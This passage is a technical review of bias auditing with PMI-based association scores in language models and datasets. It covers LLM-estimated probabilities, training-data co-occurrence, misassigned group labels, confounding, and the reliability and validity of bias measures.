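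The rule of five topics per text makes high scores even harder to reach. The average topic occurs in 5% of texts, and two such topics would have to share nearly half of their texts to reach an nPMI of 0.6. A topic model would probably merge themes that overlap so much. A fairer comparison would rank the topic pairs by nPMI and check only the highest.

The check is still useful because it tests the feature descriptions. If they had often been wrong, the high scores would have disappeared when the language model searched for the described concepts. Random pairs of features mostly had low scores, so selecting by nPMI found real co-occurrence.

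In the online comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion, and tests with the language model confirmed most of these links. This result is the closest to a bias audit, but it doesn't measure an association gap. It shows that offensive language and religion occur together more often than chance predicts, but it doesn't show which religion people insult most. A comment that insults Muslims adds to the count, and so does a comment that quotes the insult to condemn it.

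A more convincing result, unrelated to social groups, comes from 10,000 training examples for Tülu 3, an open language model. The researchers found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. This was because the developers had told another model to include the sentence "I hope it is correct" when it generated the examples. The language model that searched for correlations did not find this one.

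Jiang and colleagues then tested Tülu 3 on new prompts. The model had learned to add the sentence to mathematical problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes added it to coding questions with the same features. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained from the same base model, never added it. The experiment confirmed a prediction about behaviour based on a count in the training data. The association was real, and the researchers had not made it easy to find.

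Weaknesses in sparse autoencoders affect any such count. Jiang and colleagues mention feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a feature for religion might stay inactive in texts about Islam because a narrower feature covers them, and every score that involves religion would then be wrong. The available features also depend on the autoencoder's training data, which here consists of conversations with chatbots.

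### Asking a language model for the probabilities

Counting needs many texts. An auditor with only a few might instead ask a language model to estimate how strongly two things are associated. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested whether the answers match human data. They wrote PMI as a difference between two terms:

PMI(x, y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y)

The largest dataset, with 10,469 possible answers, comes from a study in which people saw a word and gave the first word that came to mind. Church and Hanks had hoped to replace this kind of questionnaire with counts, but here the questionnaire provides the correct answers. Given "shove", 94% of people answered "push", which makes up only 0.05% of all answers, so the PMI between the two words is 7.54. In a second dataset, people chose from 28 emotions to describe Reddit comments. In the smallest, 100 people judged whether one sentence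 follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

With the simplest prompt, the language model estimated PMI directly. With others, it estimated the two probabilities separately. For P(y | x), some prompts listed the correct label with a few alternatives, and the model divided 100% among them. This inflates the estimate when the list leaves out most possible answers. Suppose 5% of people would give the correct word and a total of 1% would give one of four alternatives. Dividing 100% among those five words gives the correct word 83%. PromptNCE, the method that gives the paper its name, adds the option "other", so the model can assign most of the probability to unlisted answers.

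Woodrow and Piech tested 500 pairs from each dataset. The table gives rank correlations with the human data for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on PMI for word associations, at 0.74, and worse for the other two datasets. The last column gives the correlation from ranking pairs only by how rare the label is, using the true base rates.

| Dataset | Labels | Best estimate of PMI | Best estimate of P(y \| x) | True base rates only |
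|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 10,469 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Emotions | 28 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Sentence pairs | 3 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.03 |

The best correlation with PMI was 0.78, in the smallest label space. In the two larger ones, the main obstacle was estimating base rates accurately. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates with the true values, PromptNCE's correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88 for word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 for emotions, but did not change for the sentence pairs.

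These results are less impressive when compared with the last column, which uses only the true base rates. For word associations, base rates alone give 0.86, so adding the model's estimates of P(y | x) improves the ranking by only 0.02. For emotions, adding them makes the ranking worse. In a large label space, a high correlation with PMI can come mostly from knowing which labels are rare.

As with counts, a label's base rate matters less when comparing two groups because it cancels out of the PMI gap. If the model overestimates the base rate tenfold, both groups' PMI scores fall by 2.3 and the gap between them stays the same, although the nPMI gap generally changes.

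A PMI gap cancels the base rate, which was the largest source of error but also accounted for most of the agreement with the human data. The gap depends entirely on estimates of P(y | x), which had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.27 with the human data in the two larger label spaces. Some errors in these estimates may cancel too, for instance if the model overestimates a label equally for women and men. But if it overestimates how often people describe women as emotional, that error is itself a stereotype and becomes part of the gap. None of the three datasets tests a comparison between groups.

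Asking a model the same questions repeatedly does little to improve its agreement with human data. Woodrow and Piech put the same 50 word pairs to GPT-5.2 ten times. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but 0.43 with the human data, and averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the human data to 0.44. The errors are systematic, so an auditor can't treat consistent answers as evidence that they are correct.

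### From training text to model behaviour

An association in training text is useful for auditing a model only if it helps predict what the model does. In the LAION-400M audit, Girrbach and colleagues found that gender associations in the training data helped predict the behavior of models that match or generate images. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same relationship in language models, using checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

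The tests used two collections of sentence pairs, StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. For example, one pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" people or of "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for sentence length. For OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public training data, the score on CrowS-Pairs was 46% before training, 58% after 130,000 steps and 60% after 1.9 million. It was still 60% after the later training that turned the model into a chatbot.

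For each pair, Yahia and colleagues also calculated a difference in PMI from a sample of the model's training text:

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

Two words counted as co-occurring if they were within 40 words of each other. The base rate of "Italy" cancels in ΔPMI, so with exact probabilities ΔPMI compares how often a use of "lazy" has "Italy" nearby with how often a use of "diligent" does.

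Word frequency can still distort the comparison in two ways. A language model tends to give a higher probability to a sentence with a common word, regardless of the stereotype. The researchers also added 1 to every count, which favours rare words when there are no co-occurrences. If "diligent" were ten times rarer than "lazy" and neither ever appeared near "Italy", the smoothed PMI would be 3.3 higher for "diligent".

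The researchers therefore controlled for the frequency of the words the two sentences share, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. They ranked all the values, used regression to predict the ranks of ΔPMI and of the model's bias from these four controls, and correlated the residuals.

Before training, OLMo 2 1B and the older open model Pythia 1B showed no positive correlation between ΔPMI and bias. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both models and both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2, it rose sharply early in training, then stayed fairly stable, and the chatbot training largely preserved it. The correlation also appeared in most types of bias considered separately, so gender or race alone does not explain the overall result.

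With 2,106 pairs in StereoSet and 1,677 in CrowS-Pairs, even a correlation of about 0.05 is statistically significant, so a significant correlation may still be weak. The paper also reports much larger correlations, from 0.80 to 0.96, but these are between the overall bias score and the model's general language ability across OLMo 2 checkpoints, and do not involve PMI. Both quantities rise early in training and then level off, so a high correlation between them is not surprising.

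Other results from the same study show that co-occurrence can't fully explain a model's bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model, trained on the same text from different random starting points and in different orders. The models' overall scores on CrowS-Pairs differed by at most 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, a difference of 14 out of 72 pairs. Word counts in the training text can't account for this difference, because they were the same for all ten models.

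The researchers also compared 25 models trained on different data. Removing Reddit text from the training data moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentences, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A stronger test of the link with PMI would be whether changes in ΔPMI between training collections predict changes in bias. The researchers could not test this because they calculated ΔPMI only for the training text of OLMo 2 and Pythia.

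### Sentences without gendered words

If co-occurrence explained gender bias completely, a model should show no preference between "he" and "she" in a sentence whose words are equally associated with both. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* with their UnStereoEval method. They used the Pile to calculate the difference between each word's PMI with "she" and its PMI with "he", and kept only sentences in which no word's difference exceeded a chosen limit in either direction.

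Some of the sentences came from WinoBias and Winogender, two older tests about gender and occupations. ChatGPT wrote the rest, using 500 words with small gaps. In one of these pairs, the researchers compared "We appreciate that he's here" with "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

The 28 models tested, including several versions of Pythia, were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the 28 favoured "he". Making the limit stricter barely changed the results, even though the strictest limit removed about three quarters of the Winobias sentences. If strongly gendered words caused most of the preferences, removing them should have made the models look more neutral.

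Even the strictest limit allows a PMI gap of 0.65. If the logarithms are natural, a word within that limit can be 1.9 times as likely near one pronoun as near the other, which is more than the ratio of 1.65 that counts as a preference. Smaller gaps can also add up to a ratio above 1.65. If three words are each 1.2 times as likely near "he" and their effects multiply, the combined ratio is 1.73.

A more basic problem is that a PMI gap of zero does not imply that both pronouns are equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

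ln [ p(he | w) / p(she | w) ] = PMI(w, he) − PMI(w, she) + ln [ p(he) / p(she) ].

The last term depends only on how common the pronouns are. In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used, "he" was about 3.4 times as common as "she". A model that reproduced such text perfectly would favour "he" by about 3.4 to 1 next to a neutral word, and Belem and colleagues would count it as biased. This preference could matter to someone who uses the model to write stories, but it would come from the frequency of the pronouns, not from any association with the words around them.

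Pronoun frequency cannot explain all the results either. *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (AIhub, 2024), a summary by the study's first author, reports that models systematically preferred the male versions in only two of the five sets of sentences. Most models favoured "she" in a sentence about someone who plans adventurous vacations every year.

An auditor could estimate a model's general preference for "he" from a large set of neutral sentences and subtract it from the result for each sentence. Rowe and colleagues did something similar when they separated stereotypes from a general preference for masculine forms in French and Russian. Subtracting it from the result for the vacation sentence would probably make the preference for "she" look stronger, because the general preference for "he" would have offset part of it.

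## Does an association score show unfair treatment?

Suppose a chatbot's stories describe women as "nervous" three times as often as men. The weakest claim is that the word is associated with women in these stories. A stronger claim is that gender caused the difference, so the chatbot would have written about a calmer character if the same prompt had named a man. The strongest claim is that someone is worse off as a result. An association score is direct evidence only for the first claim, and even that depends on knowing who belongs to which group.

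### When the group labels are wrong

An auditor who relies on predicted gender will put some people in the wrong group. If the errors are random, they make the groups look more alike. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and a model gives a label to 15% of the women and 5% of the men. If the gender classifier misassigns 10% of each group at random, the observed rates are

- "women": 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 14%
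- "men": 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

The demographic parity gap falls from 10 percentage points to 8, and the PMI gap falls from ln(15/5), or 1.10, to ln(14/6), or 0.85. When the groups are the same size and the error rate is e, the parity gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. An auditor who knows the error rate can therefore divide 8 by 0.8 to recover the true gap. To estimate the error rate, the auditor needs some people whose gender is known.

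Classification errors shrink the PMI gap more when one group is small. If 10% of the people belong to a religious minority and the classifier misassigns 10% of each group, half of those it places in the minority belong to the majority. With the same true rates, the observed rates are 10% and 5.1%, and the PMI gap falls to 0.67.

Gender classification errors can create a gap where none exists if they are more common among people with a particular label. Suppose a model correctly tags "electric guitar" in 10% of 100,000 pictures of women and 10% of 100,000 pictures of men. Many of the male guitarists have long hair, and the gender classifier mislabels 3,000 of them as women but makes no other mistakes. Of the 103,000 people it labels as women, 13,000 have guitars (12.6%). Of the 97,000 it labels as men, 7,000 do (7.2%). The PMI gap is 0.56 although the true rates are equal. The classifier is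 wrong about only 1.5% of people, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The risk is greatest when one model supplies both labels, as in the Open Images audit, because the features that lead it to output "long hair" may also lead it to output "woman".

Missing group labels can have a similar effect. In the earlier bicycle example, 9,000 pictures with the "bicycle" tag had neither gender tag. Suppose that 4,000 of them show women whose gender the tagger missed because of their helmets, and that it missed no one else's. The true rate for women would then be 6,000 out of 204,000, or 2.9%, almost the same as the men's 3%.

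### What lending data show about inferred race

Because US lenders are not allowed to ask car-loan applicants their race, regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. They used this method to support a $98 million fine against a major lender. Later studies found that the method tended to exaggerate racial gaps, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

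In one example, a lender approves every applicant from a high-income neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. It rejects every applicant from a low-income neighbourhood, 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%. In another example, the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor finds a gap of 46.

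Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. When the lender treats neighbours alike, this gives the correct gap of 40 points. When the lender favours group B, the estimate is about 18 points, which is much closer than 46 to the correct gap of 10. With accurate probabilities and enough data, the method is exact if group membership does not help predict the outcome once the address is known.

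The researchers also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. They estimated race from the census area alone. Assigning each applicant to a single race overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighted counting understated them. As the researchers raised the certainty required to assign a race from 50% to 90%, the overstatement grew and the share of applicants left unclassified rose from 6.5% to 63%.

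Weighted counting could suit an image audit better, because a tagger's output depends only on the picture. The weighted rates are correct if a gender classifier uses the same pictures and its probabilities are right for every kind of picture, such as those of long-haired guitarists, and not just on average. The auditor needs labelled pictures to check this.

Grouping people by visible features is sometimes more useful than grouping them by how they describe their own identity. Wang and colleagues cite a facial analysis study that grouped people by skin type because racial categories change over time and between places. Visible features may also be closer to what affects an image tagger's output.

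Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, argues that auditors should disclose how many people have no group label, whether the labels are missing at random, and which groups lose the most. Tomar's nine disclosures also include how much the results change when the auditor repeats the analysis. New York City already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to give the number of people whose category is unknown.

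Tomar used US census survey data to run audits that each recommended one of several methods for reducing bias. Hiding group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. The repeats used different samples of the data, so they don't isolate random variation in the audit itself. Tomar hid the labels only from the bias-reduction methods and still used them to measure gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much missing labels distort a measured gap.

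### Stereotyped portrayal and unequal performance

Even with perfect group labels, an association score measures how a model portrays a group, not how well the model works for the group's members. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) define association bias as systematic differences in how a model represents words for different groups, and empirical fairness as equal performance for users from those groups. They argue that the two can be completely unrelated.

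In a thought experiment, a population consists of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, and each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word. Southerners use "northern" this way, so a model that classifies sentiment learns that "northern" is negative. Removing the association would make the model less accurate on southerners' text and wouldn't help northerners, who never use the word.

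Correcting how a model represents a group's name improves performance for that group only if its members use the name more often than others do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues cite evidence that people often talk more about other groups than about their own. On Chinese social media, for example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because group members use them in a different sense.

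The thought experiment shows that association bias and unequal performance can be independent, but not that they usually are. To find out, the researchers tested 13 models of the BERT generation. They used three metrics to measure how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. They then used two performance measures to compare how well the models predicted the words that men and women had chosen to fill blanks in sentences.

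Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias and performance gaps are uncorrelated, but they report only the sign of each correlation. In their published scores, the correlation between the absolute size of a model's bias and its performance gap is between −0.15 and 0.19 in five tests and 0.61 in the sixth, where more biased models had larger gaps. With 13 models, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the threshold is higher for six tests. The results are compatible with both independence and a moderate relationship. The most biased models also differed from one bias metric to another, so the metrics could hardly all have tracked the same performance gap.

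*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found a related separation in recruitment. Chen and Xiao made 620 résumés from 20 originals by changing only a section on things like community activities and interests. In most versions, this section hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. Language models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. When the models scored the résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. But this is weak evidence of equal treatment, because most models shortlisted every candidate, leaving no difference to detect.

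The format of the test could also make models appear to discriminate. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés, the selection-rate ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, where 1 would mean equal rates. The disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie, which most of them did in at least 94% of comparisons.

Van der Wal (2026) argues in *Taking a Step Back* that stereotyped portrayal may be harmful even when nobody receives a worse decision or a less accurate answer. The thesis's examples include GPT-3, which often continued a sentence about two Muslims with violence, and translation software that turned Hungarian sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "She is a nurse" and "He is a scientist". Nobody lost a job or a loan as a direct result, but over millions of interactions, such output could affect who seems competent and which careers seem attainable.

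Van der Wal rejects the common objection that language models only reflect the world, because training data overrepresent some voices and past inequalities, and widely used models help shape the society they describe. This is a good reason to audit portrayal for its own sake, but it doesn't show how much harm a particular gap causes. The thesis measures model properties that could lead to harm, not the harm itself. Cabello and colleagues also support reducing association bias to prevent stereotyped text, but they object to treating this as a way to make models work equally well for everyone.

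### Did gender cause the difference?

A gap can also come from confounding, where a third factor is related to both the group and the outcome. In the lending example, the lender approves groups A and B at the same rate within each neighbourhood, but their overall rates differ by 40 points because the groups tend to live in different neighbourhoods. So the lender did not treat neighbours differently because of their group, but a policy that depends on neighbourhood income may still be unfair.

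An auditor can change the identity in a chatbot prompt and compare the results, but can't do this with conversations that people have already had. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to remove confounding from millions of Facebook comments addressed to members of the US Congress and other public figures. They wanted to know whether the person addressed would have received a different comment if their gender had been different.

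Researchers trained a classifier to predict the gender of the person addressed from the comment alone. If it confidently predicts a woman, something in the comment is typical of comments to women, but that isn't necessarily bias. "UR hot!" is an unsolicited remark about appearance if the original post was "I love tennis!", but a relevant answer if the post was "Do I look ok?". The word "tennis" is also a misleading clue, because the data included nine female tennis players and only one male.

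To account for differences in what women and men post, Field and Tsvetkov used each post's text to estimate the probability that a woman wrote it. They matched each woman's post with a man's post that had a similar probability and discarded posts without a match. If only women ask "Do I look ok?", matching removes the replies to that question. Matched posts can be about different topics.

Matching could not control for traits unique to one person, such as being the senior senator from Massachusetts. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict which person a comment addressed from the classifier's internal representation, and trained the classifier to make this impossible. They wanted the classifier to learn what distinguishes comments to women in general, rather than comments to particular women.

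The controls removed much of the confounding, but not all of it. Before matching, the most extreme scores for the association between gender and words in politicians' posts were −34.0 and 17.9, where zero means no association. After matching, they were −7.7 and 8.5. Some US state names still influenced the classifier's predictions on its training data. The method also ignored photographs and links in the posts, and did not account for differences between the people who comment on women's posts and those who comment on men's.

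It is also unclear how much of what remained after the controls was bias. Field and Tsvetkov tested whether the classifier could sort people's own reports of subtle insults into those about gender and those about other characteristics, such as race. With all the controls, its accuracy was 57.0% after training on comments to public figures and 49.9% after training on comments to politicians. Always answering "not about gender" would have been right 56.1% of the time. Other metrics were more favourable, and the researchers point out that the controls make the task harder by discarding many comments about appearance. The most influential words still differed in a plausible way, mostly concerning appearance and sexuality for public figures and a mixture of competence and family for politicians.

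### Which associations are benign?

Some associations depend on gender without being unfair. A comment that calls a politician "Ma'am" reveals her gender but does not insult her, so Field and Tsvetkov used a list of 66 substitutions to replace obvious gender markers with neutral words.

Whether a label is benign also depends on where it appears. The association between "pregnant" and "woman" is unremarkable in medical notes. But if a chatbot writing stories about job interviews often describes female candidates as pregnant, the same association may be evidence of a stereotype. An auditor who deletes "pregnant" from the label space would miss this, so it is safer to move such labels to a separate list and check the contexts where they occur.

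Other associations reflect real differences between groups, so the auditor has to choose a standard of comparison. Cabello and colleagues give the example of "man" and "soccer", which may be more closely associated in a model than in its training data, and would not be associated at all in an ideal world. The choice can change the size of the measured bias. Suppose a country and a chatbot's stories both have equal numbers of women and men, but women make up 90% of nurses in the country and 99% in the stories. The PMI gap is ln 9, or 2.20, in the country and ln 99, or 4.60, in the stories. The chatbot's bias is then 4.60 if the standard is equality, or 2.40 if the standard is the country's actual workforce.

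Statistics alone can't determine which standard is right. The gender balance of the workforce is a sensible standard for a realistic story about a hospital, but a poor one for translating a sentence about one nurse of unknown gender, because always choosing "she" would be wrong for every male nurse.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly, so they estimate it with tests. Van der Wal treats a model's bias the same way, as a latent property that each score measures imperfectly. A score is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The table applies several of the thesis's criteria to association scores.

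| Criterion | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Parallel-form reliability | Replace "woman" and "man" with "female" and "male" and see if the ranking changes |
| Test–retest reliability | Generate new stories with different random seeds |
| Convergent validity | Compare the score with another measure of the same bias, or with harm in realistic use |
| Divergent validity | Check that the score does not mainly reflect something else, such as grammatical gender |
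| Content validity | Check that the score covers every relevant form of the bias |
| Intervention validity | Reduce the association inside the model and see if biased behaviour falls too |

A score can be reliable without being valid. GPT-5.2, for example, gave consistent estimates of PMI that matched human data poorly. Convergent validity is a particular problem in this field, and van der Wal cites several studies in which measures of supposedly the same bias had no positive relationship with each other. Agreement between measures can also mislead, since PMI and squared PMI produce the same ranking for algebraic reasons.

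Divergent validity matters when auditors compare models of different sizes. A small model that doesn't understand a prompt may answer almost at random, which can make it look less biased than a more capable model. Psychologists can test such explanations on hundreds of people, but auditors seldom have that many comparable models.

Van der Wal also notes that validity is strictly a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the score itself. A PMI gap in a chatbot's stories can be a valid measure of how the chatbot portrays women without being a valid measure of how well it serves female users.

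The PMI gap lacks some content validity even as a measure of portrayal. Van der Wal distinguishes gender stereotypes from the tendency to treat men as the default. If 80% of a chatbot's characters are men but it describes women and men the same way, every PMI gap is zero, because the measure compares rates within each group. To detect the imbalance, an auditor has to separately count how many characters are men and how many are women.
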